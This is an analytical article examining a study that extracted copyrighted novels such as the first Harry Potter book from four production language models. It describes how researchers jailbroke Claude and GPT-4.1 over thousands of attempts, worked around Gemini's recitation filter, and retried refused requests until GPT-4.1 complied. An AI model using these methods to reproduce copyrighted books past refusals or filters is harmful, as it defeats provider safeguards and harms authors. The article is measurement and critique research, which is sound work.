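Both runs were cheap next to Claude's, which cost about $120. Price alone would hardly stop anyone from repeating Gemini's run, since $2.44 is less than a new paperback costs, although the paperback includes the missing quarter of the book. Grok's run cost more than Gemini's mainly because xAI charged for far more input: about 2.1 million new tokens, against the 208,000 recorded for Gemini. (Grok's bill also lists only 24,474 output tokens, far too few for 72,078 words.)

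### Gemini's filter against reciting text

In the researchers' early trials, Gemini's API began returning empty responses after a number of requests, with a link to documentation about guardrails meant to prevent the model from reciting copyrighted material.

This was not a refusal like Claude's. The system around the model withheld the output, and Gemini itself gave no sign of declining anything.

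After the researchers changed their setup, the filter did not prevent the long runs. This wasn't a jailbreak by the usual definition, because there was no refusal to get past, but it did get around a safeguard. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion of the results that their experiments evaded system-level safeguards in Phase 2. The 76.8% describes what Gemini produced after they had got around the filter. Someone who only made the plain opening request and kept asking for more might have run into the filter long before the end of the novel.

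Some later runs still returned occasional empty responses, and the paper doesn't say whether the filter caused them. The researchers counted each one toward the limit of 300 requests but left it out of the published total. The 171 requests reported for the Harry Potter run therefore include only those that returned text, and the researchers may have sent many more. This makes it hard to tell why the run stopped. It may have produced a closing phrase such as "THE END", met a server error, or reached the 300-request limit because of the empty responses.

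Another team ran into the filter. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study whose coverage measure Cooper criticized, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model that "often resists extraction of verbatim content" and returns an empty response, with RECITATION given as the reason for stopping. *Once more, with feeling*, an article from the London Freelance Branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, quotes the passage. The *Whack-a-Mole* team used a very different method, training the models further and then giving them plot summaries instead of extracts, so the filter evidently wasn't specific to the Stanford–Yale setup.

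The same passage also concludes that if Google can recognize these works in the output, it must keep copies of them somewhere besides the model's weights. That is plausible, because a filter needs something to compare the output with. But Google could be using short digital fingerprints computed from the books, which would let a program recognize a passage without storing the readable text. The existence of a filter also adds little to the evidence about the weights themselves, since the 60,974 matched words are much better evidence.

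Neither Google nor xAI responded to the Financial Times, so its report has no explanation from Google of how a filter designed to catch recitation let most of a novel through.

### The best of nine settings

Gemini's 76.8% is the highest nv-recall from nine combinations of settings, all run on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model often repeated text it had already written, so the researchers tried three values for each of two settings that discourage a model from reusing words.

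Results varied widely between combinations. For each book, the paper charts the average and standard deviation alongside the best result. The 76.8% for this book is the maximum, so the average is lower and better indicates what a typical run recovered.

Picking the best of nine results would raise the figure even if the settings made no difference. If nine results vary purely by chance and follow a normal distribution, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Some chance variation is likely here because, as the researchers note, other parts of a commercial system can cause the output to vary even with the temperature at zero. One run for each combination is not enough to separate the effect of the best-scoring settings from luck.

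Discouraging repetition can keep a model from looping back to an earlier page. But a novel uses the same names and common words thousands of times, so discouraging repetition too strongly could drive the model away from the correct text. This is a plausible reason for the settings to matter, though the researchers didn't test it.

The study tested whether anyone could extract long stretches of a book from a production model. One success is enough to show that, so the 76.8% result still answers the question. But 76.8% is a poor estimate of how much someone would recover in a single attempt without knowing which settings to use.

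The researchers then used the winning combination for all of Gemini's other books in the main results, though it was not always the best choice. For *The Great Gatsby*, one of the other eight combinations recovered more text. Gemini's Harry Potter score has an advantage that some of its other scores lack, because the researchers tuned the settings on that book. This may explain part of the gap between the 76.8% and Gemini's results for other books, though the paper's chart of the best result for each book allows a fairer comparison.

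The $2.44 is the cost of a single run and excludes the search for good settings. All the Gemini runs on the first Harry Potter book cost $171.26 together, about 70 times as much, and produced about 2.5 million tokens of output, 24 times as many. The total may include more than the nine combinations, since the researchers had earlier tried three values of another setting on the same book.

Gemini's runs in the main results cost less than $7 across all twelve books, while the full set of Gemini experiments cost about $338. The $2.44 is therefore roughly the cost of the best run once the researchers knew how to configure it. The paper gives no equivalent total for Claude or Grok, so the fair comparison is between the $2.44, Claude's $120 and Grok's $8.16, which each cover a single final run, without the $171.

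### Grok's refusal and server errors

The researchers encountered no filter like Gemini's when they tested Grok. They also published no range of results for different settings, so it is unclear how much another run might have differed from Grok's 70.3%.

Only one of Grok's twelve final runs ended in a refusal. On *1984*, the model answered 23 requests to continue, then declined the 24th and offered instead to "continue the narrative in a way that respects the source material." Gemini's final runs contained no refusals.

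The paper describes Grok's text before the refusal as verbatim, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed counts of 9,638 matched words and 12,414 additional ones. Whatever the right numbers are, the refusal came long before the end of a book of about 100,000 words.

Grok's reply on *1984* also points to a weakness in how the researchers identified refusals. Their program searched each response for set phrases, such as "I cannot" or "can't reproduce". Grok announced that it was switching to its own version of the story. If it had switched without saying so, the program could have missed it, the run would have continued, and the new text would have counted as additional words. The results would then look the same as if the model had run out of memorized text. There is no evidence that Grok did this in other runs, but a low score without a recorded refusal doesn't prove that the weights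 contain little of the book.

Grok's API sometimes returned HTTP 500, a generic error code for a failure on the provider's side. The code doesn't indicate a refusal. When it appeared, Phase 2 ended, even if the model had been reproducing the book accurately until then.

The paper doesn't list which runs ended this way, but the request counts narrow it down. Three of Grok's runs reached 300 requests, evidently the limit. (One passage in the appendix gives the limit as 200, but another gives 300.) The *1984* run ended with the refusal. The other eight, including the Harry Potter run, which used 52 requests, must have ended with a closing phrase or a server error.

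A run that ends early can score much lower, because nv-recall always divides by the length of the whole book. If a model perfectly copies the first 30,000 words of a 90,000-word novel and then the server fails, it scores 33%. A model that copies the same 30,000 words and then invents another 60,000 also scores 33%, even though the first model might have copied the whole book if the server had kept running.

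Output length helps tell these cases apart. A short output that mostly matches the book suggests an interruption, while a long one with few matches suggests the model drifted away from the text. The 300-request limit is a less likely cause of low scores, because the researchers chose it after seeing both Gemini and Grok depart from the books before that point in early trials.

Grok's Harry Potter output is nearly as long as the novel, and 79% of it matches, so it doesn't clearly fit either pattern. If a server error ended the run, Grok might have scored higher than 70.3% with more requests. If the model wrote a closing phrase, it had probably reached the end of the story, or its own version of the end, after skipping or altering parts of the book. The published counts don't show which happened, because they give the number of missing words but not their positions in the book.

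## GPT-4.1: refusal after the first chapter

All nine of GPT-4.1's Phase 2 runs ended in a refusal, compared with only one run across the other three models. GPT-4.1's 4.0% result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* therefore depends mainly on when the model stopped complying, and is poor evidence of how much of the book its weights contain.

### The Harry Potter run

The researchers used the same kind of jailbreak on GPT-4.1 as on Claude. GPT-4.1's best response came on attempt 5,179 and reproduced 91% of the held-back text. Claude's best came on attempt 258, so GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts.

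Phase 2 lasted 31 requests. GPT-4.1's last response before it refused was "That is the end of Chapter One." The refusal ended the run, so the score covers only that chapter but is still a percentage of the whole book.

An average chapter of the novel has 4,846 words, so even a perfect copy of one would score only 5.9%. Measured against one chapter, GPT-4.1's result looks very different:

| Measure | Words | Share of the book | Share of an average chapter |
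|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4,315 | 5.2% | 89% |
| Matched words | 3,182 | 3.9% | 66% |
| Longest block | 821 | 1.0% | 17% |

(The 3.9% comes from the paper's detailed counts, which again differ slightly from its headline figure.)

About 74% of GPT-4.1's output matched the book, slightly below Gemini's 80% and Grok's 79%. The comparison favors GPT-4.1 because the other two had to continue through the rest of the novel. Ahmed and colleagues found that most runs reproduced at least part of a first chapter, and many then drifted from the text. Still, until it refused, GPT-4.1 copied the book about as closely as the models that scored around 70%.

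The researchers estimated that the run cost at most $1.37, or $0.83 if OpenAI's discount for repeated input applied. They worked from token counts because OpenAI's billing service was down. The Decoder attributes the low cost to the early refusal, which is surely part of the reason. But the estimate includes 79,825 output tokens, while 4,315 words should take only about 6,000, so either the estimate covers more than the published run or the token count is wrong.

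### Attempts compared with Claude

The paper's abstract gives the factor of 20 as an example of how many more attempts GPT-4.1 took. The main text says that this was "almost always" so, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The counts for the ten books on which both models passed Phase 1 are more mixed:

| Book | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Game of Thrones* | 7,842 | 6 | 1,307 |
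| *The Hunger Games* | 9,949 | 23 | 433 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 1,405 | 6 | 234 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 213 | 6 | 36 |
| *1984* | 183 | 6 | 31 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 5,179 | 258 | 20 |
| *Beloved* | 42 | 6 | 7 |
| *The Hobbit* | 24 | 23 | 1.0 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| *Frankenstein* | 24 | 43 | 0.6 |

GPT-4.1 took many more attempts on seven books, about as many on two, and fewer on *Frankenstein*. Two of the three exceptions are the public-domain books. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are looser for books out of copyright, because there are only two such books and *The Hobbit*, which is in copyright, took exactly as many attempts as *Frankenstein*.

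As with Claude, each count is for the attempt with the best score, which isn't necessarily the first to pass. This matters most for GPT-4.1's three largest counts, because it never produced a perfect response on those books, so a small improvement late in the search could have determined the count. For example, if attempt 40 on Harry Potter had scored 88% and attempt 5,179 had scored 91%, the table would show 5,179, even though attempt 40 had already passed. The paper doesn't give the first passing attempt, so the factor of 20 may overstate how much harder it was to get GPT-4.1 to comply.

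GPT-4.1 also failed Phase 1 on two books that Claude passed. Its best response reproduced 53% of the held-back text for *Catch-22* and 28% for *The Da Vinci Code*. These failures could be due to refusals or incorrect wording.

### Where the other runs stopped

According to the paper, all the text extracted from GPT-4.1 in the main runs came from first chapters, and the model didn't always reach the end of one. On *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* it stopped after one request to continue, with 206 words of output. For *The Hunger Games* the paper reports zero requests to continue, so the output is only the 132-word response from Phase 1. The run on *Beloved* lasted three requests, and the run on *1984* lasted 61.

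Needing more attempts to pass Phase 1 didn't predict an earlier refusal in Phase 2. GPT-4.1 continued to the end of the first chapter of the first Harry Potter book, which had taken thousands of attempts in Phase 1. It stopped almost at once on *Beloved*, which had taken only 42.

### Testing each chapter separately

The researchers suspected that their main procedure was missing text that GPT-4.1 had memorized. In a follow-up, they tested each chapter separately, starting from its first sentence, and retried requests that the model refused. They then combined the matching passages from all chapters without counting any part of the book twice.

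This recovered more text than the main runs. It also showed that GPT-4.1 could refuse a request and later comply with an identical one.

Even inconsistent refusals can keep someone who gives up at the first one from extracting a whole book. If a model refused one request in a hundred at random, the chance of making 480 requests, the length of Claude's Harry Potter run, without a refusal would be 0.99^480, or about 0.8%. Someone who asked again after each refusal would need only a few extra requests. GPT-4.1's refusals were probably not purely random, since the one on Harry Potter came exactly at a chapter break, but a single run is still weak evidence of where the next one would stop.

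The follow-up results aren't comparable with the other models' main scores because the researchers gave GPT-4.1 more of the book (17 opening sentences for the first Harry Potter novel instead of one) and more chances to comply. They introduced the new starting points and the retries together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The extra sentences can't themselves make up the additional matches, because a block still needs at least 100 matching words.

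The follow-up took far more computing than the main runs. By the researchers' higher estimates, all the GPT-4.1 experiments across eleven books cost about $122, compared with about $4 for the main runs. That total is close to the cost of Claude's Harry Potter run alone.

The amount of text that can be extracted may also depend on whether people use the API or the web interface. In an early trial in ChatGPT's web interface, the researchers extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not reliably do through the API. They concluded that their API figures may understate how much text can be extracted from the products people ordinarily use. This was an informal trial with one public-domain book, and the paper doesn't name the model that ChatGPT was running. The main results include no Phase 2 run of GPT-4.1 on *Gatsby*, so there is no score to compare it with.

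### What a refusal can and can't show

The 3,182 matched words in the Harry Potter run show that GPT-4.1 memorized those passages. It may also have memorized some or all of the 79,200 missing words, because a model can refuse a request for text it has memorized. A model that had memorized only the first chapter would get the same score as one that had memorized the entire novel if both refused at the end of that chapter.

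Earlier work had already found that an OpenAI model had memorized text that its safeguards kept it from outputting. Cooper describes experiments from 2024 in which Javier Rando trained ChatGPT further and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from it. The researchers were not measuring text from the added data, so the articles had to come from OpenAI's original training. The further training had changed how the model responded, and Cooper notes that it was no longer the version the public used.

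*RECAP*, a study by another team (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025), provides some evidence about GPT-4.1. The researchers tried to extract text from 15 copyrighted bestsellers, among other works. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when two texts share more words in the same order, even with gaps between them. GPT-4.1's average score on copyrighted text rose from 0.38 to 0.47 when the researchers gave it feedback on its attempts.

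Part of the 47% score may come from words that any two English passages share in the same order, or from the summary of each passage that the researchers supplied, so the score isn't the share of the books they extracted. But the feedback didn't clearly improve the score on five books published too recently for the models to have trained on them. That makes it more likely that the gain on the older books came from memorized text, and it fits the Stanford–Yale finding that a different procedure can extract more text from the same model.

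A model that never refuses can also have memorized text that is too improbable to extract. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues calculated how likely Llama 3.1 70B must be to produce a 50-token passage from a book for that to count as evidence of memorization. Depending on the book, the threshold was between 1 in 10^27 and 1 in 10^21. A passage with a probability of 1 in 10^20 would exceed every threshold, but a researcher would need around 10^20 responses to see it once. Outsiders can't calculate these probabilities for GPT-4.1, so they can't tell how much memorized text its refusals conceal.

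In its response to the *New York Times* lawsuit, which The Atlantic quotes, OpenAI called the reproduction of training text "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero." Refusals can make such output rarer, but they don't remove the text from the model's weights.

The results also do not show that GPT-4.1 has memorized all of Harry Potter and merely declines to recite it. The follow-up found more memorized text than the main run, but it did not establish an upper limit, and GPT-4.1 may well have memorized less of the novel than Claude did.

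### The invented *Game of Thrones* scene

GPT-4.1 diverged from the wording of *A Game of Thrones* well before it refused to continue, so the refusal doesn't explain its low score. It wrote 4,219 words over 15 requests before refusing, and almost none matched the book. The paper reports zero matched words in its text but 226 in its detailed table.

GPT-4.1 instead wrote a version of the novel's opening, in which men of the Night's Watch meet the Others, inhuman creatures with swords of ice. In one passage Ser Waymar, a young lord, turns to face them alone and whispers "For the Watch". He fights bravely but is outnumbered and falls bleeding in the snow while his companion Will looks on. Ahmed and colleagues found this passage by picking a random place in the output. They searched the novel repeatedly for phrases from the passage and concluded that it had not been extracted.

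The passage scores zero because nv-recall counts only long stretches of matching words, not shared characters or events. The scene is also not good evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on the novel, because the model could have learned who Ser Waymar is and roughly what happens to him from plot summaries or discussions of the television series.

The Atlantic used a sentence from the same output to show that a model can paraphrase a book, and called the sentence "extremely similar to a specific original work." That description is reasonable, but the article also concludes that the study proves models contain copies of books, and only the near-verbatim passages can support that conclusion.

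Measuring this kind of resemblance requires a different method. *CopyBench* (2024) uses lists of a book's events and characters. For Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the lists come from a CliffsNotes plot summary, and the score depends on how many of the items appear in a model's story. Characters already named in the prompt don't count. The *Game of Thrones* scene would probably score high on this test.

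Ahmed and colleagues made no such measurement, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 imitated the books more than the other models did.

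## Results for the other books, and errors in the published figures

Scores for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were far higher than for most books in the study. Forty-five runs reached Phase 2, and their median nv-recall was 2.0%. In 18 of them, the model reproduced less than 1% of the book being tested.

Ahmed and colleagues list each book's length and number of matched words in an appendix. The percentages below are the matched words divided by the length, so for the first Harry Potter book they are slightly lower than those in the paper's abstract.

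| Book | Words in book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 48,177 | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | no Phase 2 run |
| *1984* | 100,024 | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 69,704 | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 82,382 | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 95,343 | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
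| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 198,267 | 35.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 99,964 | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 73,566 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 292,416 | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 97,759 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 139,537 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | failed Phase 1 |
| *Catch-22* | 174,344 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | failed Phase 1 |
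| *The Duchess War* | not given | failed Phase 1 | failed Phase 1 | failed Phase 1 | failed Phase 1 |

A plain 0% means that no words matched, while 0.1% means that between 100 and 355 words matched. A near-verbatim block needs at least 100 matching words, so a total below 200 must be a single block. Grok's result for *Goblet of Fire* is exactly 100 words, so one fewer matching word would have reduced it to zero.

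GPT-4.1 passed Phase 1 on *The Great Gatsby* with a perfect response, but the researchers didn't run Phase 2 and don't say why.

At least one text version of the paper has some percentages in the wrong rows, so it is worth checking them against the counts before copying them. That version lists Gemini at 0.0% for *Frankenstein*, when the correct figure is 2.4%, and at 2.4% for *A Game of Thrones*, when the correct figure is 0.1%.

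### How recall varied between books

11 of the 45 runs recovered more than a tenth of the book, and eight of those were Claude's. The other three were Gemini's and Grok's runs on the first Harry Potter book and Grok's run on *The Great Gatsby*.

That one Harry Potter book accounts for 76% of all the matched words in Gemini's twelve runs and 63% of those in Grok's.

High recall of the first Harry Potter book didn't carry over to *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*. Claude recovered 35.6% of the later book, but Grok and GPT-4.1 produced only about 100 matching words each, and Gemini produced none.

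Claude's 35.6% might well have been higher in a longer run. After all 600 requests, Claude had written 96,703 words, less than half the length of the novel, and 73% of them matched its text. A perfect copy of that length would have scored only 49%.

The same limit applied to other long books. Claude's three runs of exactly 600 requests each produced about 97,000 to 106,000 words. *The Da Vinci Code*, *Catch-22* and *A Game of Thrones* are much longer than that, so Claude could not have completed them either. This probably made little difference to the scores, since more than 80% of what Claude wrote for each of them didn't match the book.

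The models reproduced almost none of *Beloved*, *Catch-22* or *The Da Vinci Code*. The ten runs on these three novels produced about 362,000 words, of which 3,927 matched the books' text. Half of the matching words came from Claude's run on *Beloved*, which produced more words than the novel contains.

Copyright status doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini and Grok both scored highest on a book still under copyright and second-highest on *The Great Gatsby*, which is in the public domain. *Frankenstein* is also in the public domain, but every model except Claude recovered less than 2.5% of it.

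*The Duchess War*, a historical romance, was the only one of the thirteen books that failed Phase 1 on all four models.

### What a percentage hides

A small share of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok comes to 3,749 words, or more than ten pages. The 5.6% extracted from Claude comes to 16,501 words, about a third the length of *The Great Gatsby*.

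Ranking results by matched words instead of percentage can reverse their order. Claude scored 35.6% on *Goblet of Fire* and 97.5% on *Gatsby*, but produced more matching words from *Goblet of Fire* (70,660 against 46,972). GPT-4.1 scored higher on the first Harry Potter book than on *1984*, but produced more matching words from *1984* (3,585 against 3,182).

The percentage is the better measure of how completely a model can reproduce a work, while the word count better shows how much copied text the model produced. A comparison between books of very different lengths should include both.

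Similar percentages can also come from very different outputs. Gemini scored 5.2% on *The Hobbit* and Grok scored 7.2%:

| *The Hobbit* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Words in output | 5,721 | 130,369 |
| Matched words | 4,921 | 6,910 |
| Share of output that matched | 86% | 5% |
| nv-recall | 5.2% | 7.2% |

Gemini wrote little, but nearly all of it was Tolkien's text. Grok wrote more words than the novel contains, and about one in 19 of them fell within a matching block.

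### Passages that the method could have missed

Every main run began with a book's opening. If the model departed from the book's text in the second chapter, the later requests had it continue the wrong text. A model could have memorized passages from the middle of the book and never reached them.

Open-weight models do have memorized passages scattered in this way. In their study of such models, Cooper and colleagues tested passages throughout each book, giving the model the correct preceding text each time. They found that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had memorized separate regions of *1984*, and that Meta's Llama 1 65B had memorized long stretches of the first Harry Potter book, including one that began about 190,000 characters into the file.

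It is unknown whether the production models have memorized the books in the same patchy way. A score near zero doesn't rule it out, and the chapter-by-chapter test of GPT-4.1 found text that its main runs had missed.

### Why the researchers chose these books

Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, because these were likely to be in the training data. They relied on the study by Cooper and colleagues, which covered 50 of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3.

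Cooper and colleagues deliberately chose those 50 books as a varied set, not a random sample. The set included popular novels, some academic books, and books by authors who were suing Meta. They took a 50-token passage starting about every ten characters in each book, gave it to the model, and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly.

Their results for two novels show how much memorization can vary. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. The table gives the share of each book that a model could reproduce in this way with a probability of at least 1%:

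| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

For Llama 3.1 70B, the share for Harry Potter is more than 200 times the share for *Sandman Slim*. Most of the 50 books were closer to *Sandman Slim*, and every model the researchers tested had memorized little of them.

The researchers had suspected that popular books would be memorized more, because passages from them also appear elsewhere in the training data. The results broadly fit this. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* reports that Llama 3.1 70B was far more likely to reproduce popular books than obscure ones. Mark Lemley, a co-author of the study, told the publication that they had expected a level of around one or two percent, and that the amount of variation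 was the first thing that surprised him.

Pythia 12B's training data included Books3, which contains the first Harry Potter book, yet the model memorized almost none of the novel. Low recall of *Beloved* or *Catch-22* in a production model is therefore poor evidence that the company left the book out of its training data.

The percentages in the two studies are not comparable. Llama's 90.9% for Harry Potter is close to the 92.3% that Claude's counts imply, but Llama received 50 tokens of the real book before every passage and would need around 100 attempts to produce some passages. Claude's figure comes from one continuous output started from only the novel's opening.

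The production study started with a hand-picked set of 50 books and chose most of its test books from the ones Llama had memorized best. An average of its results would therefore be an unreliable estimate for books in general, and would probably be too high for an ordinary novel. The selection could also have missed books that Claude or Gemini had memorized well but Llama had not.

### Two sets of figures for Harry Potter

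If the matched words for the first Harry Potter book are right, each published percentage implies a particular book length. None of these agrees with the 82,382 words listed in the appendix:

| Model | Matched words | Published nv-recall | nv-recall from the counts | Book length implied by the published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76,001 | 95.8% | 92.3% | 79,292–79,374 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60,974 | 76.8% | 74.0% | 79,342–79,445 |
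| Grok 3 | 56,870 | 70.3% | 69.0% | 80,839–80,954 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3,182 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 78,568–80,557 |

(The lengths are ranges because the published percentages are rounded.)

A book of about 79,360 words would fit the figures for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1. But it would give Grok about 71.7%, not 70.3%, so no single length fits all four.

The 82,382 words may include text from another book. Cooper and colleagues note that their Books3 file of the novel ends with a sample chapter, the first of the second Harry Potter book. Ahmed and colleagues also took their copy from Books3, but they don't say whether it contained this chapter or whether they removed it. If they scored the models against a file that included it, some of the missing words don't belong to the novel. This wouldn't account for the mismatch in Grok's figures.

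The file that Cooper and colleagues used also has British spellings, such as "Mum" for "Mom". The scoring program would count American spellings as mismatches with that file, but the effect should be small because the program can join the text on either side of a mismatch.

Ahmed and colleagues do not correct the percentages on their project page. The largest difference is 3.5 percentage points, and the differences don't change the order of the models. However, they affect the paper's claim that Claude recovered over 94% of four books. By the counts, it recovered over 94% of three books and 92.3% of Harry Potter.

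A careful citation would give 95.8% as the published figure and add that the paper's counts imply 92.3%.

### Other figures that don't agree

The paper gives two results for GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, zero and 226 matched words. The difference is less than a tenth of a percent of the novel, but it determines whether this run is evidence of memorization. Under the scoring rules, 226 matched words would mean that GPT-4.1 had reproduced one or two passages of at least 100 words, while zero would mean that the run provides no evidence that the model memorized any of the novel. Until the researchers say which number is right, the result can't support either conclusion.

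A more serious problem is that the bill for Grok's Harry Potter run lists too few output tokens. At about 1.3 to 1.4 tokens per word, an output of that length should take more than 90,000. Three of Grok's other runs have the same problem:

| Grok 3 run | Words in output | Output tokens billed | Requests to continue | Average words per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 72,078 | 24,474 | 52 | 1,386 |
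| *A Game of Thrones* | 251,025 | 85,441 | 195 | 1,287 |
| *The Hobbit* | 130,369 | 43,374 | 115 | 1,134 |
| *1984* | 22,052 | 6,925 | 23 | 959 |

All four runs have about one billed token for every three words. They also have far more words per request than Grok's other eight runs, none of which averages much above 400. Those eight have about two to three tokens per word, an error in the opposite direction.

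Claude's figures pass the same check, with between 1.3 and 1.6 output tokens per word in all twelve runs. Gemini's Harry Potter run also passes, at 1.4, but six of its other runs have fewer tokens than words. On *1984*, for example, Gemini's output has 29,873 words and 6,550 tokens.

The researchers calculated nv-recall from the output text, not the bills, so a billing error wouldn't change a score. But Grok's 56,870 matched words are more than twice the number of tokens billed for the entire run. The two numbers can't both be correct, and because the researchers have not released the output, outsiders can't tell which is wrong. This makes Grok's 70.3% less reliable than the figures for Claude and Gemini. The run's $8.16 cost is also uncertain because it comes from the same billing data.

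The paper's output token counts for GPT-4.1 are mostly too high. In eight of the nine runs, they come to more than five tokens per word of output. For *The Hunger Games*, the paper lists 12,331 output tokens, although the output was 132 words long and the researchers sent no requests to continue.

The cost table for GPT-4.1 includes Phase 2 charges for *Catch-22* and *The Da Vinci Code*, which never reached Phase 2 on that model. For *A Game of Thrones*, the paper gives the cost as $0.16 in one table and $0.38 in another. The amounts are tiny, but the inconsistencies are a reason not to use the GPT-4.1 costs for anything precise.

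### Misreadings in news coverage and summaries

The Decoder's chart caption for *A Game of Thrones* mistakes missing words for extracted ones. It conflicts with the article's own text, which gives GPT-4.1's score for the novel as zero and Grok's as 1.3%. GPT-4.1 wrote only 4,219 words, so it can't have reproduced nearly all of a novel with more than 292,000.

Grok reproduced 9.6% of *1984*, or 9,638 matched words, not the 69% given in some summaries of the study. Its whole output for the book was 22,052 words, which would be only 22% of the novel even if every word had matched. The 69.0% in the detailed table is Grok's result for the first Harry Potter book.

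PPC Land's *Stanford researchers extract entire copyrighted books from AI models* gets the main percentages right but makes some smaller errors about Claude:

- It reports that successful jailbreaks often took hundreds of attempts. For ten of the twelve books that passed Phase 1, Claude's best response came within 43.
- It puts the cost of the nearly complete books at about $55 to $135 each. The four runs cost between about $40 and $120. The $135 was for *The Hobbit*, which Claude did not reproduce nearly in full.
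- It gives Claude's longest block as 8,732 words, from *Frankenstein*. The block from *The Hobbit* was slightly longer, at 8,835.

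## Whether the four models can be ranked

The four Harry Potter percentages look like a ranking, and it is tempting to argue from them as follows:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the most of the book and GPT-4.1 the least.
- All four models took the same test, so the differences come from the models.
- A model that outputs more of a book has memorized more of it, so Claude memorizes the most.
- A model that outputs less of a book is less likely to leak one, so GPT-4.1 is the safest.

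The results support a statement about the four models' scores, but not a ranking of the models. Ahmed and colleagues say they do not claim that Claude in general memorizes more than the other three models, or that any of the four resists extraction better than another.

Claude had the highest nv-recall on all twelve books that reached Phase 2, often by a wide margin. On *Frankenstein*, it produced 65,714 matching words, compared with 1,684 for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

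Below Claude, the order of the other three models changes from book to book. Gemini beat Grok 3 on the first Harry Potter novel, but Grok beat Gemini on seven of the other eleven books. GPT-4.1 came last on six of its nine books, but it produced more matching words than Grok on *Frankenstein* (1,377 against 1,052) and came second on *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, with 105.

Claude's lead is so consistent that it is unlikely to be luck. But the researchers tested the models under different conditions, and conditions that favored Claude on every book would also produce a consistent lead.

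### How the tests differed

| First Harry Potter book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attempts up to the best Phase 1 response | 258 | 1 | 1 | 5,179 |
| Limit on requests to continue | 600 | 300 | 300 | 200 or 300 |
| Requests to continue | 480 | 171 | 52 | 31 |
| Why the run stopped | Not a refusal or the limit | Unclear | Closing phrase or server error | Refusal |

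(The paper gives both limits for GPT-4.1. None of its runs came near either.)

The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, so each score depends partly on how well that tuning went. Gemini's 76.8% is the best result from nine combinations of settings, and the researchers don't report how many combinations they tried for the other three models.

The limits on length differed too. Claude could not have finished a very long novel within its 600 requests, while Grok wrote 251,025 words for *A Game of Thrones* in 195 requests. But Claude got 1,000 requests for *The Hobbit*, more than any other model got for any book.

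Server errors ended some of Grok's runs. A fault in xAI's computers can lower Grok's score without revealing anything about the model.

These differences don't all favor the same model. The larger number of requests could help Claude, the search for settings helped Gemini, and the server errors could only hurt Grok. Correcting for them would require knowing the size of each effect, which the paper has too few comparable runs to show.

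### When two scores are comparable

Ahmed and colleagues support their caution about comparisons by citing *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). That paper, which Cooper also helped lead, discusses when it makes sense to compare attack success rates, meaning the share of forbidden requests for which an attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds.

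The paper distinguishes descriptive claims from evaluative ones. In the book study, "Claude produced 76,001 matching words in this run" is a descriptive claim, which anyone with the output and the book can check. "Claude memorizes more than GPT-4.1" is an evaluative claim that goes beyond the runs that took place, which are only evidence for it.

The paper's analogy is a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive with a new treatment and 40% with the old one. If the first figure is for survival after two years and the second for survival after three, you can learn little about which treatment is better by comparing the two figures, however many patients took part.

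Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is sound if both numbers measure comparable things accurately. They cite a published comparison that fails the first condition. One jailbreaking method scored 89% and a rival 31% on the same model, but the first team drew 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the rival method got one response per request. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

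The book study has the same mismatch. In Phase 1, Gemini and Grok got one try per book, while Claude and GPT-4.1 were allowed up to 10,000.

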